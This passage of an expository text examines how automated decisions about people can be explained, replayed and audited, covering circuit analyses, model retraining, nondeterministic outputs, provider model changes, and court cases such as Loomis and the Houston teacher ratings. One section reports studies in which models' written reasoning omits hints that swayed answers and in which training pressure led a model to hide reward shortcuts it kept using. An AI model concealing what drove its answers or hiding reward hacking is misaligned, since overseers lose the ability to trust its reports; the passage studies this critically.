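How the effect was measured mattered more than any other single choice, but most pairs still disagreed when everyone had to use the same measure. Under the strictest controls, 27.1 percent of pairs disagreed. Random circuits of the same size disagreed more often, so the search does find something about the model. But the 27.1 percent figure understates the disagreement, because about 40 percent of the pairs consist of very large circuits for which the program could produce only one statement. Without those pairs, the rate rises to about 45 percent, and to about 63 percent for random circuits.

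Mahale tested whether the circuits were interchangeable versions of one mechanism, in which case it wouldn't matter which one an analyst found. Interchangeable circuits would complete the same sentences correctly and fail on the same ones. Pairs of circuits agreed 60 percent of the time, hardly more than chance would produce given how often each was right.

These results come from one small model and one task, and Mahale had planned but not yet run a repeat on a second model. Just over half of the circuits in the comparison came from one of the four ways of measuring the effect, because the size rule eliminated most of the others. The exact percentages could easily differ in another study.

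Few claimants would care which layers were involved. Mahale also tested statements, meant for the person affected by a decision, that identify the part of the input that mattered most. Even in their simplest form, with only two possible versions, 39.5 percent of pairs disagreed. But an office doesn't need a circuit to check this. It can change the identified part of the text, run the model again and report what happened.

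### Is a useful explanation enough?

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply to this problem. An explanation may not need to be the only correct one if people can use it to predict and change what the model does. Classical mechanics has two formulations that describe the underlying world differently but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. Likewise, if an engineer suppresses some features and this stops a model from treating people differently by surname, the engineer has solved the problem, even if 500 other explanations of the circuit would have fitted equally well.

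Whether this satisfies a forum such as a court or regulator depends on the question it has to answer. The claimant's question about her surname is about the effect of a change. If suppressing the features for foreign birth changes the output from "refer" to "do not refer", those features affected the output, whichever diagram of the network is right. The court would still have to check that the features represent foreign birth and not, say, poor spelling. An expert could test that on files from people whose birthplace the court knows.

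The pragmatic reply fails if the court asks which method the model followed. In the wages example, both accounts predict every referral correctly, so accurate predictions can't show whether the network has a detector for undeclared wages. The office could choose whichever account made it look better and truthfully say that account had passed every test. Bordt and colleagues rejected post-hoc explanations in disputes because of this same discretion, and looking inside the model doesn't remove it.

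Mahale proposes a way to prevent an office from trying several analyses in private and submitting the one it likes. Whoever submits an explanation would list all the defensible settings, run the analysis with each, and report what share of them led to the same statement. A regulator could then require at least 80 percent agreement, for example, without having to decide which setting was correct. The most common statement about GPT-2 small reached only 41 percent. Agreement would not prove the statement true, since all the settings might share an error.

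### The reasoning that a model writes down

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The office's model might write that the claimant moved recently and has no wages on record for June, so she should be referred. An official could read this in a minute without understanding features or circuits. If it were a faithful account of what led to the answer, the office would need little else.

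Researchers use hints to test whether a model's written reasoning reports what influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options, such as a remark that an expert favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint changed its answer, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites an earlier study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

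Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available parameters, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was 53.9 percent for hints that played on the models' tendency to defer to other people's opinions. A caseworker's note that the claimant has a bad attitude could act as this kind of hint. The model might refer her because of the note and then write only about her address and wages.

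By a simple keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts contained an acknowledgement of the hint, compared with about 28.6 percent of the final answers that followed. An office that stored only the answers would lose most of these acknowledgements. All such rates depend on how researchers define an acknowledgement. In earlier work by Young, three ways of classifying the same cases produced overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

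A model can also write reasoning that has little to do with its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests whether a model's answer depends on each written step. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18 percent of the steps were necessary, and the paper calls such reasoning "decorative". In OpenAI's o4-mini, which had learned to reason through trial and error with rewards, 74 to 88 percent of the steps were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24 percent were on the sixth, a set of medical questions. "Decorative" may be too harsh for some of the other models. If two written steps each support the answer on their own, removing either one changes nothing, just as correcting one of two sufficient facts would not have reversed the claimant's referral.

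Training can make omissions more common. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from the Google safety report that accompanies *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). To estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small run that was not part of any production model. It looked for shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task properly. During training, words about shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning left out rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

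The same thing could happen if a developer penalised a model for mentioning ethnic origin. The model might stop mentioning it in its written reasoning while surnames continued to affect its decisions. An institution that plans to rely on written reasoning should find out whether the developer rewarded or penalised the model for what that reasoning contained.

Circuit tracing can sometimes show that a model's written reasoning misrepresents its computation. In one case studied by Lindsey and colleagues, a user suggested an answer to a problem, and Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from it to write steps that would lead to that answer. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the written steps changed to match. However, they already had a good idea of what they would find, and they call the example somewhat artificial. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External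 Discrepancy* (2026) proposes to automate such comparisons, but any automatic check is still limited by what the graphs leave out.

Written reasoning is still worth keeping because it can reveal a problem, even though it can't rule one out. If the model writes that the claimant's attitude counts against her, the office has good reason to stop and investigate. If it doesn't mention her attitude, the office can test whether the caseworker's remark affected the answer by deleting it and running the model again. A language model often chooses its words partly at random, so the office should run it many times with the remark and many times without it. If the model answers "refer" in 90 of 100 runs with the remark and in 20 of 100 without it, the remark affected its answers, even if the written reasoning never mentions it.

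## Retraining and the question of which model decided

Every test described so far, from changing one fact to tracing a circuit, requires the model that made the decision. By the time someone complains, the office may have replaced that model.

Suppose the office refers another claimant, a delivery driver, to its investigators on 3 March because his score is 0.72, above the threshold of 0.70. The investigators find nothing, and in September he complains that the office should never have picked him. The office has retrained its model three times since March. An official looks him up, and the current model gives him 0.55, below the threshold.

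This explains very little, because both the model and his file have changed. In March, his wage field held a zero because his employer had filed late, and the tax authority has since supplied the missing figure. If no other change in his file affects the score, the office can separate the effect of retraining from the effect of the wage figure by running both models on both versions of his file.

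| | Records as of 3 March | Current records |
|---|---|---|
| March model | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| September model | 0.66 | 0.55 |

With all four scores, the office can tell him that the March model would not have referred him if his wages had been on file, and that the September model would not have referred him even with the zero. But if it has kept only the current model and the current records, it has only the 0.55 and can't tell whether the late filing mattered in March.

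Disagreement between two equally good models is a reason to doubt either one's result, and the driver might argue that the September score of 0.66 proves the March model wrong. But the office may have added his case to the training data, labelled "no fraud", after the investigators cleared him. The September score would then partly reflect the outcome of the investigation, which nobody knew in March.

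### What a replay needs

To replay the March decision, the office needs everything that turned the driver's records into a referral. Each missing item leaves a different gap.

| What the office has lost | What it can no longer establish |
|---|---|
| Parameters | What the March model would have returned for his records or any others |
| Data preparation code | How his records became 300 numbers, including what a zero meant |
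| Records as they stood on 3 March | Which facts, right or wrong, the model received |
| Threshold | Whether his score was high enough for a referral |
| Random seeds used in scoring | Whether a different random draw would have changed the output |
| Software and hardware details | Whether a small mismatch in a replay comes from rounding or from using the wrong version |

The old records are easy to lose, because a database that holds only current values overwrites the zero when the tax authority corrects it. The threshold can also be hard to preserve. Rotterdam referred the top 10 percent of recipients by score, so replaying one referral would require the scores of all 30,000 recipients on that day.

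Boosted trees make no random choices when they score someone, so the office would need the random seed only to retrain the model. Even with the seed and the training data, retraining may not recover lost parameters. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites research in which small differences in how computers carried out the training changed the results about as much as a new seed did.

The office could instead train a substitute as accurate as the lost model, but this would prove little. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) shows that a model can be deliberately altered to reverse its decision about one chosen person. Across four datasets, this worked for everyone in the validation data except one person, with minimal change in measured performance. In two of the datasets, the alterations could push the scores of 99.9 percent of people as high as 0.9 or as low as 0.1. The office could therefore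 produce a substitute that refers the driver or one that doesn't, and no one could tell from the accuracy figures that it had chosen the outcome.

### Scheduled updates, continuous learning and silent changes

With scheduled retraining, engineers fit the model to newer cases, test it and install it on a known date. The March version is a file that somebody can keep. A model that learns during use is harder to preserve, because it adjusts its parameters after every case or every few cases. The version that scored the driver may have existed for only a few seconds. To recover it, the office would need either a copy from that moment or an earlier copy plus a complete, ordered log of the updates made since.

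A provider can also change a model that the office uses over the internet. If it does so without notice, the office may not know it has more than one version to ask about.

Even careful retraining reverses some decisions. Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, define churn as the share of cases that two successive models decide differently. Suppose the old model is right 90 percent of the time and the new one 91 percent. If the new model only corrects old mistakes, churn is 1 percent. If the two models never make a mistake on the same person, churn is 10 + 9 = 19 percent. For 30,000 claimants, the same gain in accuracy could therefore change anywhere from 300 to 5,700 decisions.

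Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, measured how often retraining changed the predictions of small neural networks on four datasets, including one on credit. Retraining on a random resample of the same data changed 4.92 percent of predictions on average. Changing only the random seed changed 4.57 percent. A reversal after retraining is therefore weak evidence that the office has learned anything new about the person. An office that refers one claimant in ten would probably see fewer changes overall, because most people score far below the threshold, but someone who scores 0.72 is especially exposed to a reversal.

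The office could have anticipated this in March. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that the cases that change after an update are often ones on which equally good models already disagreed. If the office had trained a few alternative models at the start, it could have recorded next to each referral how many of them agreed.

An update can also add a new kind of input. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, studied models that rank emergency patients by their risk of needing admission. After they added laboratory results, which only some patients had, the top 20 percent of the ranking included 4.2 percent of the admitted patients without results, compared with 18.8 percent after retraining on the old inputs. At a second hospital, the figures were 4.9 and 22.6 percent. Overall, the update still identified more of the patients who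 needed admission.

In a points table, this happens partly because the new results carry some of the same information as the old inputs, so training gives the old inputs different weights. Those weights apply even to patients with only the old inputs. These patients also compete for places on the list with people whose new results have raised their scores. If the benefits office added bank data that it held for only half its claimants, and referred the top 10 percent, the driver might drop off the list just because his bank had supplied no data.

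### Advice that stops working

A claimant may treat a counterfactual explanation as advice on how to avoid another referral. Kostrzewa and Zięba generated such advice for one model and tested whether it still worked on others. With the method that Wachter and colleagues proposed, advice on a breast cancer dataset still worked 96 percent of the time after slight changes to the model's parameters, but only 50 percent of the time after retraining with a new seed. Patients cannot act on advice to have a smaller tumour, so this result tests the method rather than its use in real life.

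Because the method looks for the smallest change, following its advice usually moves a person only just across the decision boundary, and a small shift in the boundary can make the advice invalid. A method called RobX picks targets further past the boundary, and its advice stayed valid at least 99.4 percent of the time, however the model changed. But reaching those targets requires larger changes, so a lender using RobX might tell an applicant to earn more than its present model requires.

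People who follow advice can also make it obsolete. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) analyses what happens when a model is retrained on data from both people who have acted on its advice and people who haven't. Suppose the office tells claimants that it would not have referred them if they had reported their wages online every month. Thousands start doing so, including some who hide part of their income. Monthly reporting no longer distinguishes honest claimants, so the next model may stop giving credit for it, even though the advice was accurate when the office gave it.

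The office could avoid penalising them by honouring its advice for a fixed period, whichever model is in use.

### When an unchanged model gives a different answer

If the office uses a language model that runs on a provider's computers, a replay can produce a different output even when nobody has changed the parameters. One cause is that these models often choose words partly at random. The provider can turn this off by setting the "temperature" to zero, so the model always takes the highest-scoring word, or it can store the random seed. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls only this deliberate randomness, not differences in the arithmetic.

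Those differences come from rounding. A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then loses the second 4 the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones.

According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a language model's output can vary because the server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and its software adds numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. The same batch gives the same result every time, but its size depends on how busy the server is. As *LLM-42* (2026) describes, the small differences in the sums then spread from layer to layer and word to word until they can change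 the text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also shows that a common explanation, that the parallel parts of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for language models.

Processing texts in a batch instead of alone changes a model's choice of word only when the two best candidates are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's choices when it processed texts alone and in batches of 32. Of 32,640 choices, 62 changed, all among the 4.3 percent where the top two scores were closest. But one changed word can change the rest of an answer, and on a set of maths problems, 53.8 percent of the answers differed somewhere.

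Thinking Machines Lab sent a large model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

If the office's model returns only "refer" or "do not refer", batching can reverse the output only when the two options are nearly tied. If the model writes out its reasoning first, batching might change the wording early on and lead to a different conclusion. To replay the March output exactly, the office would have to recreate the batch, which depended on other customers' requests that the office never saw.

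*Same Probe, Different Numbers* cites research in which models' outputs also changed with the type and number of graphics processors and the precision of the arithmetic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that models with identical public parameters have performed differently at different hosting companies. In its own tests of OpenAI's service with fixed seeds, however, the outputs diverged at only a few positions.

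Engineers can remove the effect of batching by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that other engineers have since cut the slowdown from about 61.5 percent to about 34 percent. That seems acceptable for decisions about people's benefits.

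An office that tests whether its replays are reliable should use texts of different lengths. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's experiments, batching changed the scores at more than half of the steps in texts of 256 tokens, but at none in texts of 512. An official who tested only 512-token files would wrongly conclude that batching didn't affect the scores.

If exact replay is impossible, the office can run the same model on the March file many times. If the model outputs "refer" in 992 of 1,000 runs, the original output was typical. If it does so in 520, the driver's referral was close to a coin toss, and he ought to know that.

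### An audit that outlived its models

Repeated runs don't help if the provider has changed the model. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, examined how long findings about providers' models remain true. Facchini gave language models a startup's pitch and a profile of its founder, and asked whether to invest and how much. Founders with the same pitch differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in total to models from five providers.

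Within a year of the first round, Google and Mistral had retired their models, and a hosting company had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the service Facchini used. The fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same dated name, but it behaved differently. On average, it gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more than other founders in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026. This premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and a premium for French names over White American ones fell from 0.30 to zero. Five weeks later, the elite premium was 0.38, which suggests that the drop over the year was more than random variation between runs.

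The evidence is good but not overwhelming. When Facchini tested nine effects together, the chance of seeing differences this large without any real change was about 1 in 200. None of the nine was significant on its own under the strictest test, which allows for the small number of founders' names. The stored 2025 responses also don't record which model answered. Facchini therefore concludes only that behaviour under the same model name differed, and leaves open whether OpenAI had changed how it ran the model or had substituted another.

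Facchini calls the first kind of change version drift and the second product drift. Google documented a case of product drift on 8 October 2026, when it wrote in its changelog that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An office that didn't read the changelog would not have learned this from the model's responses.

Providers promise anywhere from no notice to six months' notice before retiring a generally available model. Facchini could check two of these promises, and in both cases the provider had promised six months and gave three. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or legal compliance, but the company gave no reason for giving less. The driver complained six months after his referral, so even six months' notice would barely have helped him.

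From these results, Facchini develops a theory of "evidence anchoring", which concerns whether the audited property belongs to one model or to a whole class of models, and who controls changes to the model. The preference for elite universities belonged to the class, since it appeared in all 16 runs of the main comparison, but its size and form changed between models. In DeepSeek's newer model, the gap in funding rates between founders from elite universities and other founders grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. The gap in amounts among those funded shrank from about €30,000 to €9,000, so an auditor who looked only at amounts would have reported an improvement.

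On this theory, an audit of a single model no longer applies once the provider changes it, even if the bias persists. Neither the institution nor its regulator can tell from the audit when this has happened. Facchini suggests auditing successive models as a class, or giving institutions stable versions, proper notice of changes and a version label on every response.

Class audits would help a regulator but not the driver, whose referral came from one version on one day. He needs the stable version and the label, and even the label may not be enough. The elite premium in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks while the model name in its responses stayed the same, although Facchini can't rule out ordinary variation between runs.

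### France's rule on algorithms that revise themselves

In 2018, the French parliament passed a law that allowed public bodies to make more individual decisions by algorithm alone. A group of senators challenged it before the Constitutional Council, which can review laws before they take effect. They argued that self-learning algorithms might change the rules they apply, so officials could not know which rules had produced a decision.

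The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018) upheld the provision on these decisions, partly because it only lets an algorithm assess people by rules and criteria that the public body has defined in advance. The Council also relied on three conditions:

- The body must state that it used an algorithm and describe its main features on request. If secrecy prevents this, the algorithm can't be the sole basis of a decision.
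- People must be able to appeal to the administration, which then has to decide without relying on the algorithm alone.
- The algorithm must not process sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

Finally, the body must keep control of the algorithm and of how it changes, so that it can explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm to them. The Council concluded that an algorithm able to revise its own rules without the body's control and validation can't be the sole basis of an individual administrative decision. *France* (Lanna, 2026), a survey of the country's law on automated decisions, lists the duty of control and explanation among the current requirements.

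A model clearly fails this test if it learns during use and nobody checks it. Scheduled retraining can pass if the body validates each version, but the Council did not define validation. An official who checks only a new version's accuracy has confirmed which model will run, but doesn't know what rules its 500 trees contain. *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024), a report by France's ombudsman, the Defender of Rights, observes that in machine learning people choose the goal, the training data and the measures of success, but the algorithm itself defines the rules. Rules produced this way fit poorly with the requirement that they be "defined in advance".

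The Council derived its ban from the duty to explain, so the stricter reading seems better. Validation should include checking that the body can explain individual results. The same reasoning should apply when a provider silently changes an algorithm, because the body can't control a change it doesn't know about, even though the algorithm isn't literally revising itself.

The ban covers only decisions that rest on an algorithm alone. The benefits office could reply that its officials make the final decision on every claim. The Defender of Rights questions whether this is enough. It also asks whether the risk scores that French family benefit funds use to choose people for checks should count as decisions.

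### What an archive preserves

An office that builds its own model can avoid most of these difficulties by freezing each version before using it and archiving it with the records it scored. In a checklist in *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, asks for a record of each update, how the version changed and how this affects the outputs. Replay also requires the version itself. Storage is no obstacle, since a model the size of Rotterdam's would fit in less than a megabyte, and 300 numbers for each of 30,000 claimants take up about 72 megabytes. An office that rents a language model can archive only what it can obtain under its contract.

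With an archive, the office can run the March model on the driver's March records and get 0.72 again. If an official knows that his employer filed late, she can fill in the wages, get 0.60, and show that the zero made the difference.

Without that clue, she could replay the decision a thousand times and get 0.72 each time without learning which of the 300 inputs mattered. Changing the inputs one at a time can miss some that helped determine the result. Finding a fixing set (facts that are enough to settle the decision) can be as hard in September as it was in March, because the archived model is just as complex. An archived language model might likewise reproduce its answer word for word without showing whether it had inferred from a surname that someone was born abroad.

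Some methods also need the other claimants' records as they stood in March. Shapley values depend on the comparison population, and a search limited to realistic alternatives compares the driver with people on file.

The office should therefore archive the whole population's records and analyse each referral on the day it is made. If it refers one claimant in ten, that means 3,000 analyses. They won't answer every question someone might raise later, but an analysis dated March could not have been chosen in September to suit the office's defence.

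## Models the institution does not own

The office can archive a model only if it has a copy. Suppose instead that a company, the provider, built the scoring model and runs it on its own computers. The office sends the provider its claimants' records and gets back a score for each. The cleaner with the zero in her wage field still scores 0.74 and still gets a letter asking for her bank statements. When she asks why, the office has only her records, her score, and a contract that treats the model as the provider's trade secret.

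Secrecy accounts for only part of what the office doesn't know. The provider could check in minutes whether its program writes a zero into an empty wage field, so an order to disclose would settle that question. But even with full access to the model, the office may be unable to find the smallest set of facts that was enough to refer her, because no known method is sure to find it in a reasonable time when the model has hundreds of trees. An office that confuses these two problems may expect disclosure to answer all its questions, or may accept complexity as a reason for the provider to withhold facts it could easily supply.

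### What each kind of access allows

| Access | Replay | Operative determinants | Post-hoc explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past outputs only | No | Facts that always went with a referral among people already scored | Only from a stand-in fitted to past scores |
| Unlimited queries | Yes, if the provider still runs that version | Can confirm that a change flips the decision, but can seldom prove that some facts fix it | Yes |
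| Code without parameters | No | Only for rules written into the code | No |
| Code and parameters | Yes, without the provider's help | Yes, as far as the computation is feasible | Yes |
| Training data alone | No | No | No, though it can supply a comparison population |

The office can use past outputs to test whether a zero in the wage field and a recent move were enough for a referral among the 30,000 people on file. It needs only their records and scores, not the model, provided that the same version of the model scored them all. The claimant can't run this test because she has only her own score.

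With unlimited queries, the office can resubmit her record with June's wages filled in. If the score falls to 0.44, the office knows from one run that the missing wages made the difference. The usual post-hoc explanation methods also need only this level of access. But if the office submits 300 prepared numbers instead of the original record, it can't see the step that turned a late filing into a zero. It also has to trust that the provider answers its test queries with the same model that scored her, and providers sometimes update models without notice.

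Code is less informative for a trained model than for ordinary software, because much of it consists of instructions for combining inputs with parameters, which are numbers stored in another file. An official reading the code might learn that empty fields become zeros, but not how much a zero adds to the score. An expert who also has the parameters and the claimant's records can rerun the decision on any suitable computer. The training data doesn't help with rerunning it, but can show whether the patterns in the model deserved trust.

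The kind of access needed also depends on who will use it. The office needs to be able to query the model for years, because complaints arrive late. A court's expert might need the code and parameters for only a few weeks. The claimant could do little with 500 trees, but she could use a web page that let her change an entry in her own record and see the new score.

### A secret score in a criminal sentence

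Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included a risk assessment from COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to score the risk of misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending, each from 1 to 10. Loomis scored high on all three.

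The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. The judge cited them anyway, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, when ruling out probation. The judge sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of his COMPAS scores because Northpointe did not disclose how it weighed the factors or calculated the scores. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected this argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had seen the same assessment as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his history, such as a count of 12 earlier arrests, and could have corrected any wrong answers. The judge also had independent reasons for the sentence and had said it would have been the same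 without COMPAS.

The court ruled that a score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely stay in the community. It also required reports containing COMPAS scores to warn judges that the tool's method is secret and that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. The reports must also mention that studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk, and that it needs continued checking as populations change.

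Seeing the answers helped Loomis less than the court suggested. If the true number of arrests had been 11, he could have proved it, but neither he nor the judge could have found out whether the correction changed his score. The warnings have a similar weakness, since a judge who learns that a method is secret still doesn't know whether this defendant's score is too high or too low. The court's better argument is that the judge had other reasons for the sentence, but nobody can confirm that it would have been the same without the score.

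Outsiders have tried to work out COMPAS's formula from its scores. The news organisation ProPublica analysed the scores of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high risk than white ones. Rudin, Wang and Coker used the same county's data to reconstruct part of COMPAS in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020). They found that the scores did not seem to vary linearly with age, contrary to Northpointe's description. After allowing for this, they found that the scores did not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history. This changes the likely explanation for the difference in error rates, though the difference remains.

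They also found many defendants with long criminal histories and low scores, which suggested mistakes in the data. Without the formula and all the inputs, they couldn't be sure that a particular low score was a mistake. They had learned something about how COMPAS treats age from thousands of outputs, but they couldn't tell from those outputs why one defendant got a 3.

### Teachers who could not check their scores

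Houston's school district resisted a request to check the arithmetic behind its teacher ratings, and it couldn't check the arithmetic itself. In Loomis's case, the company's customer was not the one resisting. From 2011 to 2015, the district rated teachers partly by "value-added" scores, which compare the growth in their pupils' test results with the state average. The software company SAS calculated the scores and divided each one by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. The result determined which of five ratings the teacher got. A teacher at −1.99 was "below" average and one at −2.01 was "well below". The district aimed to retain no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

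Nine teachers and their union sued the district. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the United States District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that SAS had refused to reveal its algorithms to the teachers or the district. The district admitted that it did not verify the scores or pay anyone else to do so. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still failed to reproduce the scores.

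Even with the rest of the code, a teacher could not have checked her score without everyone's data, because each score depended on how other teachers' pupils had done. One wrong entry could therefore affect everyone's result. The district told teachers that it wouldn't recalculate just one score, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change all the other reports. An office that refers the top 10 percent of claimants has the same difficulty. It can't give one claimant the other claimants' files, so someone she trusts would have to check the ranking for her.

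The judge considered separately whether SAS had applied its method correctly to the right data, which a replay would test, and whether the method measured good teaching. On the first question, the judge compared the teachers to air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests that nobody could repeat because the samples were gone. Teachers with no meaningful way to check their scores could also lose their jobs by mistake, so their claim that this denied them a fair procedure could go to trial. The teachers lost on the second question because the Constitution lets a government use a blunt tool as long as it is a rational one.

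The district objected that the teachers had no right to put SAS out of business. The judge agreed that SAS could keep its secrets, but thought the remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The case settled before a final judgment. American School & University reports that the district paid $237,000 in legal fees and agreed to stop using the system.

Like the judge in Wisconsin, the district had said that the score was only one factor. The Texas court did not believe this, because the district had targets for removing teachers with low scores. It seems right to test such a claim by looking at how the institution uses the score. The benefits office would fail that test, because it sends everyone above 0.70 to the investigators, whatever else is in the file.

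### The code behind an electricity discount

BOSCO is a Spanish program that checks whether people meet the legal conditions for a discount on their electricity bills. It is not a trained model, so the dispute over it isolates the problem of secrecy. In 2018 Civio, a Spanish organisation that campaigns for open government, asked the responsible ministry for the program's specification, test results and source code. According to the judgment of Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo, 2025), the national transparency council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code. The ministry handed over a functional description and test cases showing how the program would treat different kinds of applicant. A lower court thought these documents were enough to see how BOSCO worked and whether it worked correctly.

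But a specification describes what programmers were supposed to write. Civio argued that BOSCO had wrongly refused the discount to widows and asked large families for consent that the law doesn't require. With the code, someone could follow a widow's application to the line that rejected it and look for similar errors.

The Supreme Court ruled for Civio in September 2025. According to the summary by Civio (2025), which has an interest in reading the judgment broadly, the court gave weight to the fact that BOSCO decides automatically, gives no reasons, and can deny the discount to thousands of people through a single error. The government's intellectual property claim was weak because it owned the program and wasn't selling it. The court took the security risk more seriously. Government experts had warned that attackers could use the code to reach databases that record disabilities and gender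 violence. The court replied that designers can generally foresee such risks, that outside scrutiny can also uncover flaws, and that a general warning can't automatically block access to the code. At the end of 2025, Civio was still waiting for the code.

A claimants' group could not count on the same result against the benefits office. The provider is a company that disclosure could harm, so the argument about ownership would be harder to win. Even if the group won, an order for "source code" might produce only the code that adds up the outputs of the model's 500 trees, and not the trees themselves. The request should also name the parameters, the data preparation and the threshold.

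### What Rotterdam's files did and did not reveal

Lighthouse Reports had all of this for Rotterdam's welfare model, along with the training data. It could run the model on invented recipients to measure the effect of being a woman, which no specification would have shown. The model relied mostly on age, and queries alone would not have revealed how few young people were in its training data.

Full access still left some combinations of inputs untested, the language code unexplained, and no way to tell from the files which of the "yes fraud" cases were honest mistakes. These gaps would have remained even if Rotterdam had published everything on the day it first used the model. The access also could not help a recipient dispute an investigation, because it went to the wrong people and came too late, after the city had stopped using the model in 2021.

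### Where the trail ends in X's published code

A provider might offer the office a compromise by publishing its code but not the model. The social network X has done something like this with the system that chooses which posts people see. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined about 615,000 lines of the published code. They traced each decision back from the finished timeline until they reached its source or found that the source was missing. They also checked whether the running system could reach each piece of code. Without that check, they would have mistaken 36 references in abandoned code from 2023 for gaps in the current system.

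They sorted the components into four classes:

- **Fully inspectable:** the logic and its values are both in the release.
- **Parameter-dependent:** the logic is there, but X sets the values elsewhere.
- **Interface only:** the code calls an outside service or model that X has not released.
- **Opaque:** the release contains only a name.

One of their examples is a reply by a paying "verified" user, which the system considers for someone who doesn't follow that user. A rule that drops posts more than 48 hours old is fully inspectable. An unreleased model then estimates the chances of 15 reactions, such as a like, and the code combines them roughly like this:

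score = 0.75 × 0.75 × (weight 1 × chance of reaction 1 + weight 2 × chance of reaction 2 + …)

The reply's score is multiplied by 0.75 twice, once because the viewer doesn't follow the author and once because the post is a reply. X can override both factors when the system runs. Every weight in the release is set to zero, so X must supply the real ones from somewhere else. A reader can therefore follow the reply through the whole process but can't calculate its score.

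Bekavac and Mayer found 13 such dead ends, including both ranking models and the real values of the weights. The effect of being a paying user, for example, has become harder to trace. In 2023, the code multiplied the scores of paying users' posts by 4 when shown to followers and by 2 when shown to everyone else. In the 2025 release, those boosts are gone or no longer run. The ranking model now receives the author's verified status as an input, so paying might still raise a post's score, but nobody can tell by how much.

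The 2025 code can also use labels, such as spam or "slop", that X's language model, Grok, assigns to posts. The release doesn't define these labels. Bekavac and Mayer add that publishing Grok's prompts and parameters would not make the labels reproducible, because the model might label the same post differently a second time. This is slightly too pessimistic, since engineers can make a language model's answers repeatable, though X would have had to do this when it created the label. X also stores each label, so an auditor with the stored copy could replay the ranking without running Grok again, but still wouldn't know why Grok labeled a post slop.

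All these findings concern the published code. Bekavac and Mayer can't confirm that X runs it, and they did not analyse a rewritten version that X released in January 2026. The benefits office would face the same doubt if its provider published code but kept the running system private.

### What a college can do with the scores alone

Some institutions try to correct a provider's model without access to it. Colleges buy early warning systems that predict which students may drop out, so that advisors can contact them. The contracts generally forbid access to the model, so the college can adjust only the scores or the cutoff. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario to test how much these adjustments achieve. They used a research model in place of a commercial one and barred themselves from inspecting, changing or retraining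 it.

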